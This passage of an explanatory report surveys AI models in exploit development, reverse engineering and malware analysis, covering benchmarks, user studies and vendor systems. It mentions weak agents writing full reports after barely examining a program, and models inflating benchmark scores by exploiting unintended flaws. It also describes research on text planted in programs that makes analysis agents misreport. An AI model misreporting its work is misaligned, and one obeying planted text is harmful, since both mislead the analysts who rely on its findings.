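The software around the model affected the results, though much less than the choice of model did. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-5.5 completed one exploit and gained some control inside the sandbox on 20 flaws instead of 13, at about a fifth of the cost. Lee and Brumley also sent models reminders during the task, such as to keep going or to submit what they had. The reminders raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22 and cut Gemini's number from 16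 to 8, although Gemini also had about three times as many technical failures in those runs.

Lee and Brumley think more turns wouldn't have helped the weaker models, which had reached the limits of their reasoning. Their best evidence is that failed attempts ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. They also argue that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last, but their own figures don't support that. In its successful runs, Mythos Preview could read and write inside the sandbox by about turn 60 and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200, only two or three times as many turns.

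Even capturing the top flag is not a complete attack. Cheng and colleagues compare running code in V8 to taking over one browser tab, and Chrome has further barriers between a tab and the rest of the computer. ExploitBench doesn't test whether an exploit can evade security software or work when the attacker is unsure which version the victim has. It also doesn't test moving from one computer to others, which evaluators study on simulated networks called cyber ranges, such as the one in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

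### A perfect score four months later

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 78.5% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had a stronger model for this work, Mythos 5. The company reported in July that Opus 5 had improved at finding vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them, so the two skills don't always advance together.

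These percentages are more generous than they may seem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model gets five attempts at each flaw and full marks if any of them achieves code execution. If none does, its score is the share of the 16 flags it reached. Epoch AI charts the average across attempts instead. If a model achieves code execution in one of three attempts and reaches eight flags in each of the other two, it scores 100% for that flaw under the best-attempt rule but averages 67%.

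Still, code execution is one of the flags, so Astra's score of 100% means it achieved code execution on all 41 flaws. In May, Mythos Preview had done so on 18, or 21 counting its runs with reminders. Astra got its full score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

OpenAI suspects the score is inflated, because Astra may have learned about these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given. It then recalled a different V8 flaw from the following year that was also present in the old version, and used it to get code execution. ExploitBench's final check confirms that the agent's code ran, but not which flaw the agent used.

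Models often take such detours when they can. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws, uses a second model to judge whether an exploit used the intended flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 226 of the benchmark's tasks, but in 69 of those it did not use the intended flaw. The difference wouldn't matter to an attacker, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a model can exploit a flaw it has never seen.

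To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. Part of the drop may come from scoring, since OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of code execution, which allow no partial credit. The newer flaws may also be harder. But Sol's fall from 78.5% to 5.5% suggests that the original benchmark is a poor measure of how often a model can finish an exploit for a newly disclosed flaw.

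Astra also used two zero-days during that test, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In a separate assessment led by experts, it combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. This attack reached well beyond the single browser tab that ExploitBench covers. In Irregular's outside assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found a new memory flaw in a widely used database and ran code with the database server's privileges.

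In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI made Astra generally available about four months later, but trained the standard version to refuse to write exploits.

### What a fix gives away

ExploitBench gives every agent the patch because real attackers have it too. All nine models that Lee and Brumley tested reached the changed function or lines on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. The two researchers regard this as mostly an exercise in reading the patch.

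The picture frame's maker has the same problem. Its update adds a size check to the code for editing captions. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can see the check and guess that the old version accepts captions of any length. Even if the maker publishes no source code and announces only "improved stability", an attacker can compare the compiled programs.

Some fixes reveal how to trigger a flaw as well as where it is. Many V8 patches include a test that triggers the flaw, so that developers will notice if it returns. An attacker can use that test as a starting point for a proof of concept. A project could withhold the test until most users have updated, but an agent that understands the fix may not need it.

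The owner of a digital picture frame is safe only if they install the update before an attacker has a working exploit. Suppose the owner installs it 10 days after release. If an attacker needs 14 days to study the fix and build an exploit, the owner has four days to spare. If an AI agent cuts that time to one day, the frame is exposed for nine days.

In the ExploitBench runs where Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox, it took about two hours on average to do so. For one WebAssembly flaw, it reached code execution in all three attempts, at a median cost of $43. A real attacker would then have to make the exploit work on other people's computers, so these times and costs are closer to a lower limit than to a forecast. Google has already found attackers using a framework for analysing patches.

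### Minus seven days

*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites a finding from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* report that the mean time-to-exploit has dropped to minus seven days. This seems to show that the safe period has already disappeared.

The measure is the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw, and is negative if the attack comes first. The mean covers only exploited flaws.

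Zero-days can pull that mean far below zero. Suppose attackers exploit seven n-days five days after the patch and three zero-days 35 days before it. The mean is (7 × 5 − 3 × 35) ÷ 10, or minus seven days, even though no attack began a week before a patch and most began five days after one. Czarniak infers from the mean that attacks often come a week before a patch exists, which may be true but doesn't follow from that figure.

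Faster reading of patches also can't produce a negative number, since attackers can't study a patch that doesn't exist yet. At most, it can cut the wait for an n-day to zero, which in the example would move the mean from minus 7 to minus 10.5. But the mean would fall just as far for reasons unrelated to AI if the three vendors with zero-days took about 12 days longer to release their patches, or if investigators traced those three attacks about 12 days further back.

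AI could also lower the mean by helping attackers find more zero-days, but the mean would be the same if they had found those flaws by hand or bought them. It also excludes flaws that nobody attacked, which account for nearly all flaws.

A better test would look at n-days alone, report the median, and compare the period before capable models with the period after. Google's finding that n-days account for most of the growth in exploited vulnerabilities in 2026 is somewhat more relevant, but it measures how many flaws attackers exploited, not how quickly they did so.

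### Why defenders build exploits

Companies that fix software have good reasons to want working exploits of their own, such as proving that a flaw is serious. A maintainer may put off fixing a flaw reported only as a crash, but has much less reason to wait if the reporter can show that it gives an attacker control of the machine.

Czarniak offers a sample formula for deciding which flaws to fix first, scoring each from 0 to 100. Technical severity makes up 20% of the score, the importance and exposure of the affected system 40%, and the threat of attack 40%. The threat is rated 25 for a complex, theoretical exploit, 75 once a proof of concept exists, and 100 once relevant attackers are using the flaw.

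Suppose a flaw has a severity of 80 and sits on an internal machine that scores 25 for importance because it holds no sensitive data. The flaw's total is 36 if the exploit is only theoretical and 56 if there is a proof of concept. On an internet-facing system with customer data, the same flaw scores 66 even without a proof of concept. Under this formula, a proof of concept matters a lot, but less than where the vulnerable software runs.

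The formula also gives 75 to any proof of concept, whether it only crashes the program or gets most of the way to taking it over. Lee and Brumley suggest that defenders use their flags to distinguish these cases and first fix the flaws on which an agent gets furthest. This works better for raising a flaw's priority than for lowering it. In May, a team that tested the 41 V8 flaws with any of the eight public models might have concluded that nearly all were hard to exploit, but by September Astra had full marks on every one.

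Exploits are also useful for testing a fix. Czarniak warns that a crash can mislead an agent, since a malformed input may bring down an unrelated process and look like a success. Running the same input on the fixed version, as ExploitBench does, helps rule this out. If both versions crash, either the fix doesn't work or the crash had another cause.

If only the old version crashes, the fix works for that particular input. The maker of the picture frame would still want an agent to try other lengths, other fields and other routes to the same copy operation.

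## Reverse engineering compiled programs

An attacker comparing two releases of the picture frame's software usually has only the compiled programs, as does a researcher studying a product whose vendor keeps the source code private. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions and discards what the processor doesn't need, including comments and variable names. Many vendors also remove function names before they ship a program.

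Types disappear too. The frame's source code might define a photo record with a date, an owner and a 256-byte caption. The processor only needs to know that the caption starts 64 bytes into a block of memory. In the source, the code for editing captions might look like this:

```c
/* Replace the caption of a stored photo */
void edit_caption(Photo *photo, Message *msg) {
    memcpy(photo->caption, msg->text, msg->length);
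}
```

A decompiler would return something closer to this:

```c
void FUN_00012a40(long param_1, long param_2) {
    memcpy((void *)(param_1 + 64), (void *)(param_2 + 8),
           *(uint *)(param_2 + 4));
}
```

Both versions copy some bytes. The decompiler has recovered where the bytes come from, where they go and what determines how many are copied. The name `memcpy` survives because the program has to look up this shared library function by name. Everything else is an address or an offset. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) gives the example of `local_48`, a typical decompiler name that describes where the program stores a value but not what the value means.

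The compiled program also lacks the definition of `caption`, which showed the 256-byte limit in the source. The researcher has to infer the limit from other functions, such as the one for new photos, which still compares the length with 256.

### A model beside the analyst

Plug-ins for decompilers let an analyst ask a language model about the function on the screen. For *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues built one to test in an experiment how much this helps. To choose its features, they first surveyed 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About 64% had asked for summaries of functions, 29% for help identifying well-known functions, and 28% for help renaming variables. Only 17% had asked the model to look for vulnerabilities. A quarter of the respondents found the models highly useful, and about two-thirds found them occasionally useful.

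Suppose the analyst asks for a summary of the function above. The plug-in sends the model a description of the task, the format for the answer, a short example and the function's decompiled text. The model might describe the function as copying a variable amount of data between two records, and propose the name `copy_record_data`. That is accurate but not very helpful. The analyst has noticed that a nearby function logs the words "caption saved", so they name the function `edit_caption` instead and define a photo record with a caption at offset 64. The decompiler then shows the new names wherever the program uses them, which makes the next function easier to read but would also spread a wrong name.

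Models do better with standard algorithms. Base64, a way of writing binary data as text, uses a fixed alphabet of 64 characters, and the small cipher TEA adds the same unusual constant in every round. Experienced reverse engineers look for patterns like these, and many copies of them appear in models' training data. One novice in the experiment was "kinda mind blown" by how quickly the model recognised both algorithms.

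### Forty-eight people and two programs

Basque and colleagues recruited 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts, and wrote two small programs for the participants to analyse. RPC is a server that takes remote commands, and Secrets is an encrypted file manager. Each had 26 functions and a little over 400 lines of source code, and contained a piece of text that only an administrator should be able to read. Each participant analysed one program with the AI features and the other without them, assigned at random. They could choose among several models, with GPT-4o as the default. Apart from the plug-in, their only analysis tool was the decompiler IDA Pro. They had no debugger and could not run the programs.

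Participants then explained in writing how to obtain the hidden text. Two researchers scored each write-up from 0 to 8. Seven points were for specific discoveries, such as naming an encryption algorithm or noticing that a password depended on the clock, and a fully correct solution earned an 8. The two researchers' scores matched on 82 of the 96 write-ups. The main outcome was the understanding rate, the score divided by the minutes spent.

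Novices averaged 0.07 points a minute with AI and 0.04 without it, an improvement of about 98% based on the unrounded rates. With AI, their rate did not differ significantly from the experts' rate. Experts did slightly better with AI, but the difference was not significant.

The novices' gain is less certain than it first appears, because Basque and colleagues give two different figures for the novices' rate without AI. The headline result uses 0.04, but the check that experts really were better uses 0.06, which would make the gain much smaller. The higher figure is close to the average of the rates without AI (0.04) and with AI (0.07), so it may include the sessions with AI by mistake. With only 24 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that novices had become as good as experts.

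The outcome measure also favors people who stop early. Someone who gives up after ten minutes with one point has a higher rate (0.10 points per minute) than someone who works out the whole program in 100 minutes (0.08). Basque and colleagues kept incomplete solutions if the participant had made a valid attempt, so a higher rate could reflect more understanding, less time or both.

Not every novice benefited. When participants used AI, novices had five of the ten highest rates and nine of the ten lowest.

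AI changed how the experts spent their time more than their overall result suggests. With AI, they worked through four functions that implemented common algorithms up to about 2.4 times faster. But they took at least three times as long on two functions with custom logic, and kept returning to one of them. Basque and colleagues conclude that the experts shifted their effort to the unusual code instead of finishing sooner. The experts may have chosen to do this because they had time to spare, or the model's explanations may have confused them.

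The self-reported labels seem reasonable. Experts reported an average of six years of experience and novices two, and without AI the experts scored 4.79 to the novices' 3.12. A bigger limitation is that neither program contained obfuscation, deliberate changes that make code harder to understand. Real programs are also often much larger. The researchers recruited most participants through personal and professional contacts and wrote most of the prompts themselves.

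### More names, but not more understanding

With AI, the number of names, types and comments recovered per program rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. People who created more of these by hand tended to understand the program better, but the number created by the model was not significantly related to understanding.

The quality of the model's names explains some of this. For the 13 functions that implement known algorithms, the model's names were right 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. For 37 other functions, the model was right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. So the model was most accurate on functions that say little about what makes a program distinctive. If a Base64 function is labeled correctly, the analyst can skip it, but still has to work out how the server identifies administrators.

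Basque and colleagues also suspect that people learn by choosing names themselves. To type `edit_caption`, the analyst has to decide that the function changes an existing caption instead of storing a new one, and the picture frame's flaw depends on that difference. An analyst who accepts a ready-made name can skip the decision. In the study, participants who read a model's summary and then renamed the function themselves tended to have higher understanding rates.

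These are only correlations, though, and people who already understand a program can name more of it. To test the idea, researchers would have to supply names to a random half of participants and have the rest write their own.

The same problem affects the study's advice about timing. Eleven participants asked nearly all their questions about a function on their first visit to it. They averaged 0.13 points a minute, compared with 0.08 for everyone who used AI. Basque and colleagues infer that models help most at the beginning. But someone who finds a program easy has less reason to return and ask again, so the habit could be a result of fast progress rather than its cause.

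### The overflow that wasn't there

Participants asked the model to find vulnerabilities in only 34 of about 1,500 requests, and those who did so more often tended to understand less. Three participants reported a buffer overflow in RPC that did not exist. The model had suggested it to each of them, in a different function each time, and they spent more than three times the average time on those functions.

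Basque and colleagues report that false vulnerabilities hurt some experts, but they don't say how many of these three were experts. Experience gives only limited protection here because an overflow is a perfectly reasonable suspicion. Ruling one out takes the same slow tracing as confirming a real one, and the participants couldn't run the program to settle the question. One expert who checked a different warning wrote, "It said there was a UAF, but it's not." (A UAF, or use-after-free, is a flaw in which a program uses memory that it has already given up.)

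A summary from EURECOM, a French research institute involved in the study, makes the problem sound much more common, saying that AI suggestions sent people after false leads in about 20% of sessions. The paper doesn't support this figure. It counts 20 of 96 write-ups with a misunderstanding of any kind, and people working without AI wrote half of those.

### When the agent drives the decompiler

The models in that experiment dated from 2024 and mostly received one function at a time. In October 2026, a partly overlapping team tested nine newer models on the same two programs (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, *Humans vs. Machines*, 2026). Each agent operated IDA Pro itself, without human help, using tools to open a function, list everything that calls it or rename a variable. Each agent made five attempts at each program, again without a debugger.

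The table shows average scores out of seven, since this study dropped the eighth point. Doria and colleagues ranked the humans by understanding rate.

| Humans or model | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 humans | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 humans | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom 10 humans | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
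| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The statistics rule out the possibility that the three best models trail the top humans by more than one point. Those models took about 11 minutes per program, while the humans took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so organisations with enough hardware can run it on confidential programs themselves.

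The comparison may slightly favour the agents. The programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training. The scoring also gives points for mentioning particular facts. An agent that lists everything it found will earn those points, but a person explaining how to get the hidden text may not bother to name an algorithm they recognised.

The agents also worked differently from people. On RPC, the top humans mostly followed calls from one function to the next, and about 86% of their function views were repeat visits. The three best agents jumped around the program and read nearly all of it once, and 8% of their function views were repeat visits. They had tools for renaming things but never used them.

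This suggests that naming may not always be part of understanding. People seem to need names as notes because they can't remember 26 functions in detail, whereas an agent can keep the text of all 26 in its context window. When Doria and colleagues gave agents the original source code instead of decompiled code, the three best agents read far fewer functions and understood the programs just as well. Losing the names and types seems mainly to have made these agents read more.

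Weaker models had trouble with the tools. In 12 of the 17 attempts that scored zero, the agent made at most two meaningful tool calls but still wrote a full report. A novice who saw only the report might not notice that the agent had barely looked at the program.

Some of these models could analyze code that they failed to find on their own. Gemma 4, which can run on a single graphics processor, scored 3.2 on RPC when it had to fetch the code itself and 6.8, about the same as the best humans, when its prompt contained the whole decompiled program. On Secrets, no weaker model caught up when given the whole program.

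### Larger programs and harder puzzles

An agent can read a whole program in one pass only if the program fits in its context window. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real programs and found that 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications were too big for a window of a million tokens. Disassembly, a listing of the processor's individual instructions, takes up about twice as much space as decompiled code.

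For programs without public source code, Anthropic has Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source from the stripped program. Agents then search both versions for flaws, with instructions to check their findings against the original. This check is important because, according to *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, agents that rewrite decompiled code can lose focus over many rounds, improve a readability score in unintended ways, and introduce small errors that change how the program behaves. An agent rebuilding the picture frame's software might well add the missing length check, because a sensible programmer would have included one, and the copy would then no longer contain the flaw. Anthropic says it found flaws in closed-source browsers, operating systems and phone firmware this way, but it gave no technical details because none of the flaws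 had been fixed.

Program size is one obstacle for AI agents, and recognising a program's main algorithm is another. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles and recorded how far each attempt got. On the harder of the two puzzle sets, successful and failed attempts were equally likely to work out the program's control flow, meaning which parts run under which conditions. At the next step, 76% of the successful attempts recognised the main algorithm, compared with 46% of the failed ones. Agents that succeeded then tended to write a program to compute the answer, while those that failed tended to reread the same code.

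Benkraouda and colleagues then repeated failed attempts with more money, more rounds or instructions to keep going. Only 10% to 15% of them succeeded, which the researchers take as a sign that the agents lacked skill rather than resources. But the larger budget was only $5 per puzzle instead of $3, so the result doesn't show what a much longer attempt could achieve.

They also tested whether the models had memorised the answers. On the easier set, Opus 4.7 could give the exact answer to 7% of the puzzles from their descriptions alone. On the harder set, no model could give any. When the researchers renamed the harder puzzles, GPT-5 failed 30% of those it had solved before, and Opus 4.7 failed about 8%. Some of these failures probably had nothing to do with the names, because the researchers reran only puzzles that a model had solved in a single attempt, and some of those successes were probably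 lucky.

### Programs built to resist analysis

Software makers and malware writers sometimes protect their programs against reverse engineering. *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (Nishizaka, Fujiwara et al., 2026) tested whether such protections stop agents, using 24 puzzles from 2025 competitions, most of them protected in some way. The three agents had up to three attempts at each puzzle. They could run the programs, and at least two of the agents had a debugger. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 19 puzzles, Claude Code 15 and Codex CLI 14. In all, 21 of the 24 puzzles were solved by at least one agent.

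Some protections hide a program's code until it runs, or interfere with the tools used to observe it. The agents often got around these, but doing so made their sessions longer, and they sometimes lost track of what they had found earlier. All three agents failed to solve one program that blocked every attempt to debug it, and no human team had solved it in the competition either.

Other protections make the code much more complicated than it needs to be. For example, a program can translate its most important logic into instructions for an invented processor, which no ordinary decompiler can read. Eight of the puzzles did this, and agents solved six of them by writing their own tools to interpret the instructions. When complicated code did stop an agent, the agent had often chosen a standard method that suited more familiar programs, which Nishizaka and colleagues call training bias. Agents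 also tended to stick with a plan long after it had stopped working.

Misdirection works on agents because they readily trust what they see. One puzzle used the XTEA cipher but included constants that resembled those of other ciphers, and agents named the wrong cipher in several attempts. The cues that help a model recognise a standard algorithm can therefore also be used to fool it. Another puzzle contained a decoy function that never runs, and several agents carefully solved the decoy.

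People did better than the agents on a program that used a modified version of open-source software, in which the puzzle's author had scrambled the numbers that stand for each instruction. Human solvers looked up the original source code and found where the numbering was set. The agents also had internet access, but they examined only the compiled program and assumed the standard numbering. Only 3.5% of the human teams solved this puzzle, and some of them may have used AI.

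Nishizaka and colleagues also took the decompiler away from two of the agents. Codex still solved 14 puzzles, and Claude Code solved 17 instead of 15, a difference that could easily be chance. The agents had mostly used the decompiler to navigate the program, and read the processor's instructions directly when the details mattered. In one puzzle, the decompiled code hid details that Claude Code needed, and Claude Code solved it only without the decompiler.

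That is surprising, since *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) finds that agents usually work from decompiled code when they study a program without running it. Doria and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of decompiled code depends on the model. When they put all of RPC into the prompt as decompiled code, the open-weight models gained 2.7 points on average, while the leading commercial models gained little. Disassembly gave the open-weight models no clear improvement. Vendors who rely on confusing the decompiler may therefore slow down a person or a weak model more than a strong one.

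*Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (2026) shows that text planted in a program can act as instructions to a model reading the decompiled code and cause the model to misreport what the program does.

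## Analysing malware

A malware analyst reads the same kind of decompiled code as a vulnerability researcher, but usually while other people wait for answers. Suppose an accountant opens an email attachment, gets suspicious and calls the security team. The analyst has to decide whether the file is malicious. If it is, the team needs to know what it does, for example whether it copies documents or passwords, and how to find the same program on the company's other computers. They also want to know whether it is linked to earlier attacks, since that may help them predict what the attackers will try next.

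### What an agent can take over

*AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (Zeltser, 2026) lists tasks that an analyst can hand to an agent, including taking a first look at the file, writing scripts to decode hidden text, explaining functions, and drafting detection rules and a report.

Agents are well suited to decoding because the analyst can check the result. Malware authors often scramble the text in their programs so that a simple search for web addresses finds nothing. A model might guess an address correctly from the scrambled text, but a wrong guess would look just as convincing. Zeltser recommends having the agent write a decoding script instead, because the script produces the same output every time and the analyst can read and reuse it.

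Analysts can also test detection rules. Some rules look for a fixed trait, such as the address of the attacker's server, while others look for behaviour, which is harder to describe correctly in advance. In *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2*, Botelho (2026) had Claude draft eight rules from a static analysis of some malware, set up a Windows machine in the cloud and run the malware there. Four of the rules failed to fire. After Claude investigated and revised them, all eight fired. The cloud machine cost about $0.36, not counting Botelho's Claude subscription.

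Without that test, nobody would have known that half of the rules were useless. But the perfect final score comes from the same malware that Claude used to fix the rules, so it doesn't show whether they would catch the next version or how often they would raise false alarms on a clean computer.

### Evidence, intent and attribution

A draft report saves typing, but the analyst still has to decide how confident to be in each claim. Zeltser suggests asking whether the evidence is a piece of text, code that could do what the claim describes, or an observation of the program doing it. Suppose the accountant's attachment contains the name of a file that stores cryptocurrency keys. The name could be left over from a borrowed library. A function that opens the file and sends it to a server is much better evidence that the program can steal keys, but it doesn't show that the program stole the accountant's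 keys.

Intent is harder to infer from code. Makers of legitimate software also block debuggers and pack their programs (compress or scramble the code, which is restored when the program runs), so Zeltser tells analysts to challenge an agent that treats either practice as proof of malice.

Attribution depends even less on the code. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, a malware family that requests code from Google's Gemini model while it runs. Google found many slightly different samples that a single user had submitted to VirusTotal, a public scanning service. The developer was also testing delivery through the chat service Discord. Google concluded that one person or a small group with limited skills was probably still experimenting, and it did not link the malware to any known group. An agent with a single sample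 would have had very little of this evidence.

A model asked to attribute malware might offer a name even without enough evidence. *LCC-LLM* (2026), which proposes a system for malware attribution, warns that current models can produce unsupported indicators and invented claims about threats. Zeltser advises analysts to hide earlier reports from the agent, because it may reuse their conclusions, and to check which findings came from the sample itself.

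### Four tools in a row

A chatbot given decompiled malware may produce a tidy, confident report full of mistakes. SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* attributes many of these mistakes to the input. One tool garbles a web address, another presents compiler-generated code as the malware author's own, and the model reports both as facts. SentinelLabs, the company's research team, built a system for macOS malware that checks each tool's output against the others'.

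The system has one agent for each of four reverse-engineering tools: radare2, Ghidra, Binary Ninja and IDA Pro. The radare2 agent goes first and lists its findings. The Ghidra agent receives the list, accepts or rejects each claim using Ghidra's output, and adds its own findings. The other two agents then do the same. Each agent has instructions to be sceptical and must give a reason for every rejection. In a second round, the agents review one another's claims in a different order. A separate agent then writes the report and gives a program address for every ability it describes, so a person can look it up.

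In a sample of the SysJoker malware, radare2 showed an underscore in the path to the attacker's server where Ghidra correctly showed a slash. A detection rule with the underscore would have missed the real traffic. In another sample, the second round stopped the system from mistaking ordinary text from the Go programming language for an address on the Tor anonymity network. It also removed a nonexistent "download" command that had come from a quirk in Binary Ninja's output.

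In cases like these, the agents could notice a discrepancy between the tools' outputs. The system is probably weaker when the tools agree. All four agents normally run on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so if one agent misunderstands a correctly decompiled function, the others may well repeat the mistake. The tools also examine the program without running it, so they have little to analyse if the malware unpacks its main code only at run time.

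Checking could also remove true findings. At first, only Ghidra's agent noticed some scrambled text in a sample of the WizardUpdate malware. The other three agents confirmed it after they were told to consider whether Ghidra's agent was right or hallucinating. A majority vote on the agents' first answers would have rejected the finding.

SentinelLabs also had to decide how the agents would use the tools. Many systems use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to other software. With MCP, an agent could request one function from IDA Pro, then everything that calls it, and so on. SentinelOne estimates that analysing a function this way typically takes 15 to 50 requests. An agent that doesn't check where the program uses a certain constant may also miss the decryption routine.

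SentinelLabs instead wrote a fixed script for each tool that saves all the text, imports, function signatures and cross-references to a file. This removes the risk that an agent fails to request something, but the agent can no longer query the program as new questions come up. Early versions of the scripts printed "Analysis complete" even when a tool had failed, and the agent then produced nonsense from an empty file.

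One IDA Pro file can take up more than 100,000 tokens. The second round uses fewer tokens, about 44,000 for one agent, because the agents review a list of claims instead of the raw output. SentinelLabs uses a stronger model, Opus 4.6, to coordinate the work and write the report, which costs 30% to 50% more than using Sonnet throughout. SentinelOne doesn't give a price per sample.

The published evaluation is limited. SentinelOne named four samples and used one of them, SysJoker, to compare the system's output with human analyses. It doesn't report how many errors remained or how a single agent would have done on the same four files. It attributes the system's reliability to its structure, not the model. But it also says weaker models can do worse, and it pays extra for a model that is better at noticing contradictions.

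### Keeping the analyst involved

REMnux, a Linux toolkit for malware analysis that Zeltser created, now comes with an MCP server that gives agents access to more than 200 tools. Zeltser's *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux* describes a workflow in which the analyst asks questions, the agent chooses and runs tools, and the analyst treats the answers as hypotheses to verify. A single request can run about 16 tools on a Windows program, so the agent has results to start from. This approach is a compromise between SentinelLabs' fixed scripts and open-ended exploration.

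The server also helps the agent interpret the results. For example, one tool reports a capability when a program calls GetProcAddress, a Windows function for looking up other functions. The server adds a note that most Windows programs do this, so that the agent considers innocent explanations first. Zeltser also recommends running the agent in an isolated lab, because text inside a sample can mislead the agent.

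Cisco Talos, a security research group, saw a similar bias in its own analyst-led workflow. When it told a model that a file was malicious, the model treated every function as malicious. Talos therefore described the file as unknown when it tested two models on an old IcedID malware sample with about 37 functions. It asked each model to analyse the program from its starting point, explain one particular function, and name the remaining functions.

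Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in the cloud, took about 33 minutes and cost $17.24. Devstral, running on a desktop computer, took about 87 minutes and had no usage fees. It kept stopping early, and Talos had to repeat the last request several times. Devstral also left more variables unnamed, and its comments were less useful. But running it locally kept the sample's contents, which can include a victim's data, off other companies' servers.

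Both models chose function names close to those human analysts had chosen, and some of Claude's were more informative. But Talos didn't score the names, and it acknowledges that the models may have seen analyses of this well-known sample in training. It also didn't time an analyst doing the job without AI, so the test shows what the AI help cost but not how much time it saved.

### A quarter of the malware

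In 2025, Microsoft tested an agent that decides by itself whether a file is malicious. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes how the agent reverse-engineers a file without knowing where it came from, records the evidence and delivers a verdict. A separate tool checks the agent's report against that record. In one case, the report said a function was there to interfere with debugging, and the tool flagged that claim as unsupported.

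A sanitizer can confirm a memory error automatically, but Microsoft points out that no comparable test exists for malware, so someone has to decide what counts as malicious. According to Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Microsoft's agent follows the company's public criteria, which have separate categories for malware, potentially unwanted applications and tampering software.

Microsoft first tested Ire on Windows drivers, taking malicious ones from a public database of drivers that attackers use and benign ones from Windows Update. The agent flagged 83% of the malicious drivers (its recall) and 2% of the benign ones. Of the drivers it flagged, 98% were malicious (its precision).

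The second test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems could not classify. They were newer than the models' training data and would normally have gone to human experts. Precision was still 89%, but recall fell to 26%. Ire flagged 4% of the benign files. Microsoft doesn't give the underlying counts, but for 4,000 files these rates imply roughly the following:

| | Malicious files | Benign files |
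|---|---|---|
| Ire flagged | 580 | 70 |
| Ire did not flag | 1,640 | 1,710 |

About nine in ten of the 650 files Ire flagged were malicious. But so were about half of the 3,350 files it didn't flag, compared with about 55% of the whole set. An analyst could reasonably act on the flagged files first, but would have to treat the rest almost as if Ire had never examined them.

The high precision also depends on the share of files that are malicious. Microsoft's rates imply that this was slightly more than half in each test. If only one file in 1,000 were malicious, as might happen if a company scanned everything on its computers, the error rates from the driver test would produce about 24 false alarms for each malicious file Ire caught. Microsoft hopes that Ire will eventually classify files from any source.

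A year after announcing Project Ire, Microsoft still gave only the driver results on the project's official page and wrote that Ire "will ship" inside its Defender organisation. Newer models would probably do better, given how much they have improved at reverse engineering, but the page has no newer test. Academic research doesn't fill the gap, since only two of the 100 papers on security agents that Nie and colleagues reviewed dealt with malware analysis and detection. One of the two was about evasion, and its agents got altered Android malware past detectors 97% of the time.

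### Thirty-two checks for daylight saving time

Attackers also use models, which is changing the code analysts have to read. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families padded with AI-written decoy code. Google links them to suspected Russian attackers who target Ukrainian organisations. LONGSTREAM is designed to download other malware, but its code also queries the computer's daylight saving status in 32 places. CANFAIL contains AI-written comments that point out which blocks of code the program doesn't use.

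Padding like this can defeat simple signatures, which are patterns that a scanner looks for in files. The simplest signature is a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole file, so any change to the padding changes it. An attacker with a model can easily generate new padding for every version. A signature based on the working code keeps working until the attacker rewrites that code too. The padding can also help identify the malware, since few legitimate programs need to check for daylight saving time 32 times.

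How much padding slows an analyst depends on how they read. If a script has 200 working lines and 1,800 lines of padding, someone who reads it from top to bottom spends 90% of the time on padding. An analyst who scans for telltale operations, such as a download, can skip most of it. An agent can read all 2,000 lines quickly, but it may list the decoy's administrative tasks among the program's real abilities. SentinelOne saw models make this mistake with unused library code. CANFAIL's comments make the job easier for both human analysts and agents.

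### Code that isn't in the file

In November 2025, Google reported the first malware families it had seen that use a language model while running. One of them, PROMPTSTEAL, queries a model for commands that collect system information and copy documents. Google says a group it calls FROZENLAKE used PROMPTSTEAL in live operations.

HONESTCUE asks Gemini to write a short program that downloads and runs a file. It then compiles the answer and runs it in memory. The request looks fairly harmless by itself, since ordinary installers also download and run files. (Google's one-sentence summary in May says instead that HONESTCUE requests code to disguise and modify itself. That sounds more like PROMPTFLUX, another family, and conflicts with the detailed account from February.)

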